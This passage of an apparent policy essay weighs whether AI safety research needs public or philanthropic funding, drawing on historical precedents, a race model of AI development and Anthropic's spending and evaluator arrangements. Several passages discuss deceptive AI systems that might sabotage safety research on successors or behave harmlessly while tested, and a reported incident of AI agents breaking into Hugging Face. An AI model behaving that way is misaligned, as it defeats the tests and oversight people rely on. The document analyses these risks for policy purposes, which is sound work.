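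The risks of many small steps can also add up. If each of 20 generations has a 99% chance of being safe given that the one before it was, the chance that all of them are safe is about 82%. At 95% per generation, it is about 36%. The plan also needs a safe first generation, since a deceptive system could sabotage the research on its successors. One of the 2014 topics concerns this kind of succession. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that a system can't predict everything a smarter successor would do, or the successor wouldn't be smarter. If both systems reason by formal logic, a result by the logician Kurt Gödel also implies that the first can't prove the consistency of a successor whose reasoning is similar to its own.

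To measure part of what is in dispute, Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast which new faults will appear in the next generation of AI, using only what people knew about the previous one. They would check its forecasts against generations that already exist. Repeated failures would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares, since the theory would fail even between systems that people can test. Repeated successes would support the plan of moving one generation at a time, but only for systems that had no real opportunity to take over.

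## Precedents for research ahead of a danger

Governments have paid for research on other dangers before those dangers arrived, and in some cases the outcome is now known. These cases can be compared with AI safety by how long before the danger the work began, who paid for it, whether it had a market, and whether anyone could use the results.

### Coronavirus vaccines

SARS, a lung disease caused by a coronavirus, emerged in southern China in late 2002. *SARS Vaccine Development* (Jiang, He and Liu, 2005) reports 8,450 cases and 810 deaths. Health authorities had the disease under control by mid-2003, and only sporadic cases followed, so a SARS vaccine had almost no customers. Research continued with public money. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases paid for work on tests, vaccines and drugs, and its ten-year review, *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, mentions two experimental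 vaccines that protected mice. Both used the spike protein, which lets the virus enter cells. Jiang and colleagues had identified this protein as the main trigger of antibodies that block infection.

The most important result for 2020 came from studying related viruses. The spike protein changes shape as the virus enters a cell, and an immune response to the later shape probably comes too late. *Domains and Functions of Spike Protein in SARS-Cov-2* describes two studies, one of the coronavirus HKU1 and one of the virus that causes MERS, which showed that replacing two neighbouring amino acids with prolines helps to hold the spike in its earlier shape. The original amino acids differ from virus to virus, but the same replacement works in the virus that causes COVID-19. According to *High-throughput identification of prefusion-stabilizing mutations in SARS-CoV-2 spike*, all the COVID-19 vaccines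 in the United States included this change.

That article calls a stabilised spike critical to the vaccines' effectiveness. However, *Stabilizing Prefusion SARS-CoV-2 Spike by Destabilizing the Postfusion Conformation* notes that one approved vaccine, which used a chimpanzee virus as its carrier, contained an unmodified spike. People would therefore have had at least one vaccine without this discovery.

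Research on finished vaccines did worse. After MERS appeared in 2012, Jiang, Lu and Du (2012) argued in *Development of SARS vaccines and therapeutics is still needed* that the work should continue. A team in Houston had begun developing a SARS vaccine the year before and got as far as manufacturing it for human use. Bottazzi (2020), who helped develop it, recalls in *I Never Thought I Had “Moral Courage,” until COVID-19 Happened* that SARS then stopped being a research priority and funding declined. The vaccine went into a freezer in 2016 and had not entered clinical trials when COVID-19 arrived. Nobody knows whether it would have worked against a different coronavirus, but her account shows that the money ran out when the vaccine needed a sponsor for human trials. Researchers did finish the general work, which applied to a whole family of viruses.

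### Encryption that quantum computers cannot break

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve them. No such computer existed when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began looking for replacement encryption methods in 2016.

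NIST invited researchers to submit designs, published them, and let anyone try to break them over several rounds. NIST reported on the first round in January 2019, named the third-round finalists in July 2020, chose four designs in July 2022 and issued three draft standards in August 2023. NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017, updated June 2026) dates the first three finished standards to 13 August 2024 and lists a fourth as still in development. In March 2025 NIST chose a fifth design, HQC, and SecurityWeek reported that its final standard was expected in 2027. NIST's November 2024 plan for moving users to the new standards still appears as a draft.

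The first standards therefore took eight years to produce. This is useful evidence about serial depth, for which Ord had only short business examples. Codebreakers can't attack a design until somebody has published it, and confidence in a design depends partly on how long it has resisted attack. A larger staff could have saved some of the eight years, but not all. In the summer of 2022, weeks after NIST had kept a design called SIKE for further study, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke a version of it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. If NIST had skipped the later rounds, people might have been relying on SIKE by then.

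A government agency ran the contest, and universities and companies contributed designs. The work also had a partial market. Someone can record encrypted messages today and read them after obtaining a quantum computer, so anyone with long-lasting secrets has a reason to buy protection early. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expresses this as a simple condition. If data must stay secret for x years, switching to new encryption takes y years and a quantum computer arrives in z years, people are already late if

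x + y > z

A hospital that must protect records for 25 years and needs ten years to switch to quantum-resistant encryption should begin 35 years before a quantum computer can break its current encryption, since attackers can copy encrypted records now and decrypt them later. AI safety has no close equivalent to this problem, because a future superintelligence can't retroactively harm today's customers.

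Software developers can use the new standards now. The standards have survived the attacks people have thought of so far, but nobody has tested them against the machine they are meant to resist.

### Asteroids

Asteroid defence has no customers, because nobody can sell one household protection from an impact and withhold it from the neighbours. The American government has paid for most of it. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years, and met it a few years late. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. By then, astronomers had found fewer than half. The budget was about $4 million a year in 2009 and about $40 million in 2014.

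Finding an asteroid early makes it much easier to deflect. If a spacecraft changes an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second, then on the simplest calculation the asteroid is about 300 kilometres from where it would otherwise have been after one year, and 3,000 kilometres after ten. With ten years' warning, the necessary push is therefore about a tenth of what it would be with one year's warning.

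NASA tested asteroid deflection in September 2022 with DART, a mission that cost about $325 million. The spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres across that orbits a larger one. NASA would have counted the mission a success if it had shortened the orbit by 73 seconds. The impact shortened it by about 32 minutes, from 11 hours and 55 minutes to 11 hours and 23 minutes. Rock flying off the surface added more momentum than the spacecraft did, an effect that researchers could not predict precisely without a trial. Engineers previously had only simulations and now have a measurement, although the result might differ for a denser or larger asteroid.

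### The 1976 swine flu programme

The American swine flu programme responded to a pandemic that never came. In early 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Tests indicated that it had spread among more than 200 of them, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) defends the response and draws on the experience of David Sencer, who was then director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC).

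The CDC's advisers met on 10 March. *Sencer Decides*, a chapter of Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's history of the affair, reports that most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but did not discuss these figures at the meeting. They had to decide quickly whether to manufacture a vaccine, because producers were about to slaughter the roosters that fertilised the eggs they grew it in, but the decision to inject people could have waited. Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, asked what evidence would justify storing the vaccine instead, and got no answer. Sencer's staff had already rejected storage because, they argued, vaccination took two weeks to produce immunity, and air travellers could spread the virus across the country in that time. Sencer recommended manufacture and mass vaccination as a single plan, and President Gerald Ford accepted it.

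Health workers vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and occasionally death. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Long Shadow of the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccine ‘Fiasco’* gives roughly the same number for all cases after vaccination, including some that would have occurred anyway, so these figures are approximate. *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* mentions a reported 25 deaths, although accounts differ.

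Almost all the harm to people's health came from using the vaccine. Sencer originally estimated a cost of $134 million, including $100 million for the vaccine itself. If the government had made the vaccine and stored it without using it, taxpayers would have lost most of that $100 million, but nobody would have had side effects. Fineberg told WNYC Studios that producing the vaccine was a kind of insurance, and that the government failed to separate the decision to produce it from the decision to vaccinate everyone.

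Vaccination was still defensible in March. If it would cause 25 deaths and the chance of a pandemic was 2%, it would save lives on average if it prevented more than 1,250 deaths in a pandemic. If the chance was 20%, it would have to prevent more than 125. The 1918 pandemic had killed about 450,000 Americans. But when vaccinations began in the autumn, the virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix, and no one had agreed in advance what evidence would justify stopping the program.

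More research beforehand would probably not have revealed the side effect. The vaccine had appeared safe in the largest field trials of flu vaccines up to that time. Researchers would have had to vaccinate about 300,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one extra case of a disorder that affects one recipient in 100,000. Early research on SARS vaccines did reveal a more common hazard. *Immunization with SARS Coronavirus Vaccines Leads to Pulmonary Immunopathology* reported lung damage in vaccinated mice that were later exposed to the virus. Researchers knew about this danger before anyone needed a COVID-19 vaccine.

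Funding research on an AI safety method is like buying a vaccine that the government may never use. Legally requiring every developer to adopt the method is more like vaccinating the whole population, because it could spread a hidden fault to every system at once. Unlike a stored vaccine, however, safety research can do harm before anyone adopts it, if it helps developers build stronger systems. A false alarm can also harm the people who raised it. The next health secretary dismissed Sencer, and CDC's *1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* describes how the public came to believe something was wrong with the vaccine after the government agreed to protect manufacturers from legal claims.

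### Szilard and Asilomar

Katja Grace wrote two studies for MIRI in 2015 to find out whether anything like early AI safety work had succeeded before. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) lists six features that might make such work unlikely to succeed: the danger is new, few eminent scientists worry about it, the prediction is complicated, the remedy has little other use, people get little feedback on whether the remedy is working, and the work starts at least 15 years ahead of the danger.

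At Asilomar in California in February 1975, scientists agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. They had already paused some experiments voluntarily, and everyone had observed the pause. The danger was fairly new and hard to assess, but Grace found that leading scientists took it seriously and that it came from experiments they could already do. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told her that the participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away. The dangers they did discuss turned out to be almost non-existent, although the rules improved laboratory safety in general. Asilomar is good evidence that a small field can pause its own work, but very weak evidence about research done long in advance.

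The physicist Leo Szilard is a closer match. He patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, 11 years before the first atomic bomb, and AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) notes that other scientists took little interest for at least five years. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Grace's findings about what he achieved. Szilard correctly predicted that such bombs were possible and could matter in a war with Germany. He persuaded physicists to withhold sensitive results, but the secrecy ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published his, which led several countries to start weapons programmes. Szilard probably slowed the German project somewhat, but it fell far behind for other reasons. He and Albert Einstein also alerted President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939. Roosevelt's government set up a committee, but this doesn't appear to be why the American project later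 sped up.

Szilard had excellent foresight but little influence. But he was trying to control information and persuade governments, so his case is better evidence about early political action than about early technical research. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a later report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, who argue that Szilard and his colleagues failed to influence decisions about the bomb because they weren't the ones making them. Langosco accepts only the weaker conclusion that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they deal with.

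### How closely these cases resemble AI safety

In the three successful cases, researchers could examine the danger itself or something very like it. Virologists had MERS and the original SARS virus, NASA had Dimorphos, and cryptographers knew from Shor's work what a quantum computer could do. AI safety researchers have today's models, but experts dispute whether findings from them carry over to superintelligence. The comparison with MERS is fairly good for faults that today's models already have, such as flattering users. It is much weaker for faults that might appear only in a system capable of taking over, since no one has a harmless example of those to study. Researchers in the successful cases also had a clear measure of progress, such as the time Dimorphos took to complete an orbit, while AI safety researchers have no such measure for the safety of a superintelligence.

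A more important difference is how the danger responds to a defence. An asteroid doesn't change course because engineers have built a spacecraft. Viruses evolve around immunity, but they can't recognise a trial and behave harmlessly until it ends. A deceptive AI system might, and the coronavirus and asteroid cases offer no evidence about how to test something that is trying to pass. This objection applies only to deceptive systems. If an AI system fails because it has learned the wrong thing and doesn't try to hide it, researchers can study the fault much as they would study a virus.

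Cryptography is a closer precedent because codebreakers adapt. NIST told CyberInsider (*NIST selects HQC as a backup post-quantum encryption algorithm*) that it needed a fallback in case its main encryption standard proved vulnerable, and it chose HQC because HQC uses different mathematics. AI safety researchers could also develop several methods that don't share a weakness. But NIST could rely on skilled attackers who wanted to publish the weaknesses they found, while a deceptive AI system would have a reason to keep them secret. The system might also be a better attacker than any person who had tested the defence.

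These precedents don't give a success rate for early research, because people choose such cases after learning how they turned out. Suppose governments fund 100 early research efforts and ten prove useful. If historians remember all ten successes but only three of the 90 failures, the success rate appears to be 77% when it is really 10%. AI Impacts looked for cases that shared Grace's six features, and the four examples it listed all concern nuclear weapons, including a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells. It asked whether successes are rare because such efforts usually fail or because people seldom make them, but four examples are too few to tell. Ord (2022) recommends treating the history of the atomic bomb as another traveller's account of a nearby country, which can suggest dangers and strategies but can't serve as a map. Estimating a success rate would require listing early research programmes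 from their funding records before checking their outcomes.

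## Incentives to build AI and incentives to make it safe

Premise 4 is that commercial and military incentives will not supply enough safety research in time. The main reasons to believe this come from economics. An externality is a harm or benefit to people other than those who make the decision. For example, a factory that dumps waste in a river saves money but harms the people who fish downstream. A public good is something everyone can use once it exists, so no single buyer has reason to pay its full worth. Safety research involves both, because most victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the company that caused it, and once a company publishes a safety method, its rivals can use it for free.

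Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety project costs 5 and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. The catastrophe would cost the firm 100 and the world 10,000. The firm would gain 1 from the project (1% of 100), so it declines to spend 5. Society would gain 100 (1% of 10,000), which is 20 times the project's cost. A firm can decline even if it is careful and understands the risk.

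If four other firms would also lose 100 each, the five together gain 5, which exactly covers the cost. But each does best if another one pays. Even if they shared the cost perfectly, they would have no reason to fund a project that cost 6, although society would still gain 100 from it.

The owners and staff of an AI company would die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, so they have a strong personal reason to prevent one. But this may not be enough if they expect a rival to build the same system with less care.

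### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still choose a high chance of one. In the model, each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions.

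A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, and assume that neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose a safety level of 0.9, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If one of them drops to 0.8, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.476. The other team has the same incentive, so they keep undercutting each other until both reach 0.5, where each has an expected payoff of 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Neither goes lower, because a team that dropped to 0.4 would expect only 0.238. If both had kept to complete safety, each would have expected 0.5.

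For n teams, the calculation goes as follows. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With five teams instead of two, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, both choose complete safety. The same happens if µ is 2, because skill then matters more and cutting corners gains less.

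Better information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose both teams know both capabilities, and one leads by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, its rival can catch up only by abandoning all precautions, which would make disaster certain if it won. If the leader were any safer, the rival could overtake it and still have some chance of avoiding disaster. The leader's safety level therefore equals its lead. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is a third, so the average chance of disaster is two thirds, compared with a half when neither team knows either capability. It is also two thirds if each team knows only its own capability.

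Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. Extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that took few risks. The researchers also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

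This affects proposals for AI developers to be more open. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. If every developer published such figures, rivals would learn how close the race is. But governments would need the same figures to enforce an agreed slowdown, and the model does not include agreements.

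### How well the model fits AI companies

The result assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome, that precautions always slow development, that the teams can't make binding promises, and that they all estimate the risk correctly. None of these assumptions involves harm to outsiders, so the race is a reason for too little safety in addition to the externality.

The assumption of a single winner fits today's market poorly. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long, and freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Coming second has been a good business, but it might not be if the leader could use AI to improve its AI quickly. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's registration for a share sale to mean that it will lose to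 its rivals without such self-improvement.

Precautions do seem to slow development, at least somewhat. Anthropic warned investors that its precautions might hold back its progress relative to rivals that accept fewer limits, Yeni Şafak reported. However, a reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that teams may need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. Competition would then reduce only the precautions beyond that minimum. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents a later model in which unsafe developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but bear the risk of disaster themselves. That model fits an ordinary product failure better than a catastrophe, which would also harm careful developers.

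*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. Participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, under three different maximum levels of risk to themselves. Their unsafe choices depended on the state of the competition rather than on the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. A game can't reproduce what a company director has at stake, but the result is evidence that better warnings alone would not make racers careful.

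Research that lets teams take precautions without losing as much of their lead would change how much safety they choose. Armstrong and colleagues did not consider this case, but their method covers it. Suppose earlier research halves the lead that a team gives up for each unit of safety. The two teams in the example would then both choose complete safety instead of a safety level of 0.5, and each team's expected payoff would double. Both would gain from shared research, though each would still prefer the other to fund it.

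### Armed forces

Governments may race because they fear what a rival state would do with a lead. In the model, this fear means a higher enmity, e. Shareholders in a losing company can buy shares in the winner, and its engineers can find other jobs, but a government that expects to lose its independence may see a rival's success as no better than a disaster. With two teams and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is zero at an enmity of 0.5, a third at 0.75 and a half at 1. Armstrong and colleagues left out values above 1, which would describe a team that prefers a disaster to its rival's victory.

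Officials could reason this way without being reckless by their own standards. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind was unacceptable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds a danger specific to armed groups. A military or terrorist organisation losing a race might deliberately use a dangerous system in a desperate attempt to overthrow its competitors by force.

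Military secrecy also makes safety research less valuable. A classified method can't help a civilian laboratory, and outsiders can't check it for faults. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research, and harder for the public to debate the risks. In the race model, risk is lowest when competitors lack information about capabilities, but real governments spy on each other and guess. A government that overestimates its rival's progress may drop precautions because it wrongly believes it is behind.

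Armed forces have as much reason as companies to pay for research on obedience, predictability and security, and perhaps more, since an enemy will search for every flaw. A drone that picks the wrong target may kill soldiers on its own side, and a planning system that an enemy can break into may be worse than none. But this research is about whether a system follows its commander, and it may reveal little about a system far more capable than its commander. A system that perfectly obeyed one government could also still be a catastrophe for everyone else.

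American policy in 2026 mostly reflected the fear of falling behind. The Trump administration cited the danger of losing ground to competitors when it criticised AI regulation. In September, Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that later that month, after Trump met China's president Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China's statement called it an AI dialogue. Talks could reduce hostility, and an incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither funds any research.

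### Safety that companies buy anyway

Companies would spend more on safety than the argument so far suggests, because customers don't want a product that ignores instructions, leaks their data or deletes their files. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei told Fortune that businesses want models that people can easily control and understand. On this view, a company that neglects safety loses sales, much as Cruise lost ground to the more cautious Waymo.

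Customers can also leave quickly after a failure. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Investors also have reason to care about failures. Trevor Noren, of the investment research firm Sage Road Research, told the newspaper that the more immediate question about misbehaving models was whether AI companies can keep growing.

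Courts, insurers and regulators add to this pressure. Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An insurer can charge a careless developer more, or refuse to cover it. A company that must pass an inspection before it sells a model has a reason to fund research into how to pass. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's proposal for compulsory outside testing of AI models, with a government agency that can block dangerous ones, as the American aviation regulator can ground aircraft. A rule that binds every developer puts Anthropic at much less of a disadvantage than restraint it practises alone.

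Companies have also accepted losses for safety. Anthropic delayed the training of a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). OpenAI held back a model in September after it performed poorly in safety evaluations. Such delays are expensive because more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before its filing came from models less than six months old.

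These pressures weaken as the harm grows. In the invented example, a court can make the firm pay for an accident that costs 50, so the firm has good reason to prevent it. But a firm worth 100 can lose only 100, even if the damage is 10,000. An insurer's funds are also limited. If the catastrophe kills everyone, no court or insurer will be left. A regulator can act beforehand, but only if earlier research has shown what to require.

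### What is left for others to pay for

Companies have the strongest reason to fund research that makes today's models follow instructions, because customers notice when models don't. They also have reason to pay for anything that prevents public failures, and for security, because models are among a company's most valuable assets and can be stolen. Companies have reason to fund training from human preferences too, because it produced assistants that people liked.

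AI companies have much less reason to study systems they can't yet sell, such as a text assistant far more capable than the people who rate its answers. If such an assistant is ten years away, competitors may overtake a company before then, and even if they don't, its investors can make money sooner from the next model.

A safety result that helps every developer equally may greatly benefit the world without giving its discoverer an advantage. Companies do publish some of this work, partly because researchers want recognition and partly because a rival's disaster would damage the whole industry. But the work takes computing power, money and staff from projects that would put them ahead. Anthropic told investors that safety research competes with model development for all three, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

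Companies have the least incentive to fund safety research when its findings could justify delaying a release. Suppose a company's research team shows that no existing test can determine whether its new model is honest. The company then has to postpone the release or explain to the public why it didn't. The rest of the world would benefit from the finding, but the company that funded it would bear most of the burden. A manager can avoid this problem by funding something else, without having to suppress any research.

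OpenAI has acknowledged part of this gap. When it gave $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research in February 2026, it said that outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap", as Business Today reported. It also wanted research on questions that would still matter if today's dominant AI methods stopped working. This is evidence for the gap, though also a small exception to it, since a company paid for the research.

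Some companies may be willing to give up more profit than others. Researchers who were worried about safety left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and a special share gives its founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders can't easily force them to maximise profit. The founders could therefore pay for unprofitable safety research. But they have to compete with developers who may not fund it, and they would also gain from a faster race if their company won.

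The dividing line also moves. Before 2026, few customers asked whether a developer could contain its own research models, but many more had a reason to ask after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Customers start to demand this kind of safety after a failure, which may be soon enough for faults that appear in weak systems and do limited damage. Premise 4 is strongest for faults whose first clear demonstration would be a catastrophe.

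### What the spending figures show

No leading AI company publishes a complete safety budget. Anthropic provides the most detail, so the table uses figures from its filing, its September post on computing power and its announcements.

| Anthropic's figure | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | All sales |
| Computing and infrastructure costs, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | Research, training and serving users |
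| Computing commitments since late 2025 | At least $417 billion | Future rent for chips and servers |
| Safety share of research computing | About 6% | All AI research and development, 13 to 20 July 2026 |
| Safety share of AI-driven research computing | About 12% | The part of that research done mainly by AI, same week |
| Planned safety investment | At least $1 billion | Five years, announced with Accenture |
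| Staff | About 5,300 | All employees, September 2026 |

*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not tell investors how much it spent on safety research. It told them the returns on this spending were unclear, although it believed that "the market will reward it".

A rough estimate in dollars is possible. Using Anthropic's accounts, the economist Gan found in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that at least 73% of the company's spending on computing in the first half of 2026, about $6.5 billion, went to research, model development, internal use and free users rather than paying customers. If all of this had been research and the week in July was typical, 6% of it would be about $390 million, or 2.4% of revenue. The true figure could be lower, because some of the $6.5 billion served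 free users. It could also be higher, because Anthropic calls its 6% a conservative estimate (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, 2026) and some safety research depends more on people than on computers.

The estimate also suggests that the planned $1 billion is only part of the company's safety spending. Spread over five years, it comes to $200 million a year, while the estimate for computing alone is about $780 million a year.

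Safety research costs a company the revenue its chips could have earned from customers, as well as the price of the chips. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has historically exceeded supply. A processor that runs a safety experiment could have served a customer instead. In the first half of 2026, paying customers used at most 27% of Anthropic's computing budget, or about $2.4 billion, and brought in $16.3 billion. At the same average return, the estimated $390 million of computing used for safety could have earned about $2.6 billion, though it would probably have earned less because the most eager customers buy first.

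Earlier targets were more ambitious, though they are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 6%. Gan notes that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. That was a fixed amount, which becomes a smaller share as the total grows. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Their proposal covered whole budgets and a wider range of work.

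Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a claim from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 specifically on AI safety. That is a ratio of more than 100 to 1, compared with about 16 to 1 for Anthropic's research computing. The film's safety count may include only a narrow group of specialists, and it would be much larger if it also included engineers who secure models or test them before release.

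Even exact figures for safety spending would only partly test premise 4, because they would combine research that companies have reason to fund with research that companies don't. Ghaffary describes Anthropic's 6% to 12% as going towards "safety monitoring". If this is accurate, most of that computing power protects the company from its current systems, such as the roughly 30,000 AI agents that do research and engineering work there at any one time. Such monitoring is valuable, and the company would need it even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. To test the premise directly, a company would have to report how much it spends on safety research for systems at least one generation beyond anything it plans to sell.

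### A promise to pause and its removal

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, removing a promise to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the systems it was building. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

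This is very close to the race model in which every team knows the others' capabilities. In that model, the leading team's safety depends on the size of its lead, and with no lead it takes no precautions. This overstates the effect of competition, since Anthropic kept testing its AI models and later delayed training one of them. But the race model explains why a company that worries about catastrophe would make its most expensive precaution depend on its rivals.

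Anthropic's reasoning may also be correct. If four equally advanced companies are racing and one stops, superintelligence may arrive almost as soon, and the company that stopped will have less influence over it. Anthropic has since asked for a collective version of what it gave up. In June, Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* quoted a co-founder who wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. According to Zvi, Anthropic said in its filing that it would not slow the frontier on its own. A promise that depends on everyone else has some value, but it doesn't protect the public until the others agree.

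### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The best evidence against premise 4 comes from September 2026, when Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. No law required either promise. These evaluators could find a reason to delay a model, which is the kind of finding a company has least reason to pay for.

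Anthropic acted on its promise within weeks. By mid-October it had given six researchers from METR employee-level access. It also named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes the security specialist Jacob Krell as saying that six people can't audit a frontier AI company, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they examine.

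On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that were narrower than what it had promised. Zvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these are short pilot projects on specific questions, and that the evaluators can't use the company's internal messaging system or talk to whomever they like. Apollo will have a team of six for four months. Transluce has six weeks and can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

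The agreements still limit OpenAI to some extent. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any removals affect its conclusions. But the atmosphere inside OpenAI may limit what evaluators hear. In October the company dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026), which OpenAI disputed. All three later said that the November agreements fell short of Altman's promise.

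The pledges show that companies will sometimes pay for scrutiny that could cost them money. But the companies made these pledges after a summer of public failures and resignations, when scrutiny had become valuable to their reputations, so they were not funding it ahead of demand. Evaluation is also only part of safety research. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative about situations outside the test. Bringing in more evaluators doesn't solve that problem, and a method that did would be useful to every developer.

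Most of the evaluators are nonprofits, which trained their staff before there was much commercial demand for the work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, as always, is money, because independent evaluation has no obvious business model. An evaluator that depends on money from the company it examines may be reluctant to risk losing the contract. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds, so their donors would pay to keep the evaluations independent.

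## Public and philanthropic money for safety research

When an AI company pays for safety research, it decides what the researchers study and usually what they may publish. A government or donor can require researchers to publish their results openly, choose researchers with no stake in the company, and support methods that no developer is pursuing.

Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents after the break-in at Hugging Face, shows how donors can fund independent investigators. Coefficient Giving, which mostly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, helped start Redwood and still funds it. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that organisations of this kind "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". OpenAI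 was able to choose an outside investigator in July because donors had funded one before there was any demand from customers.

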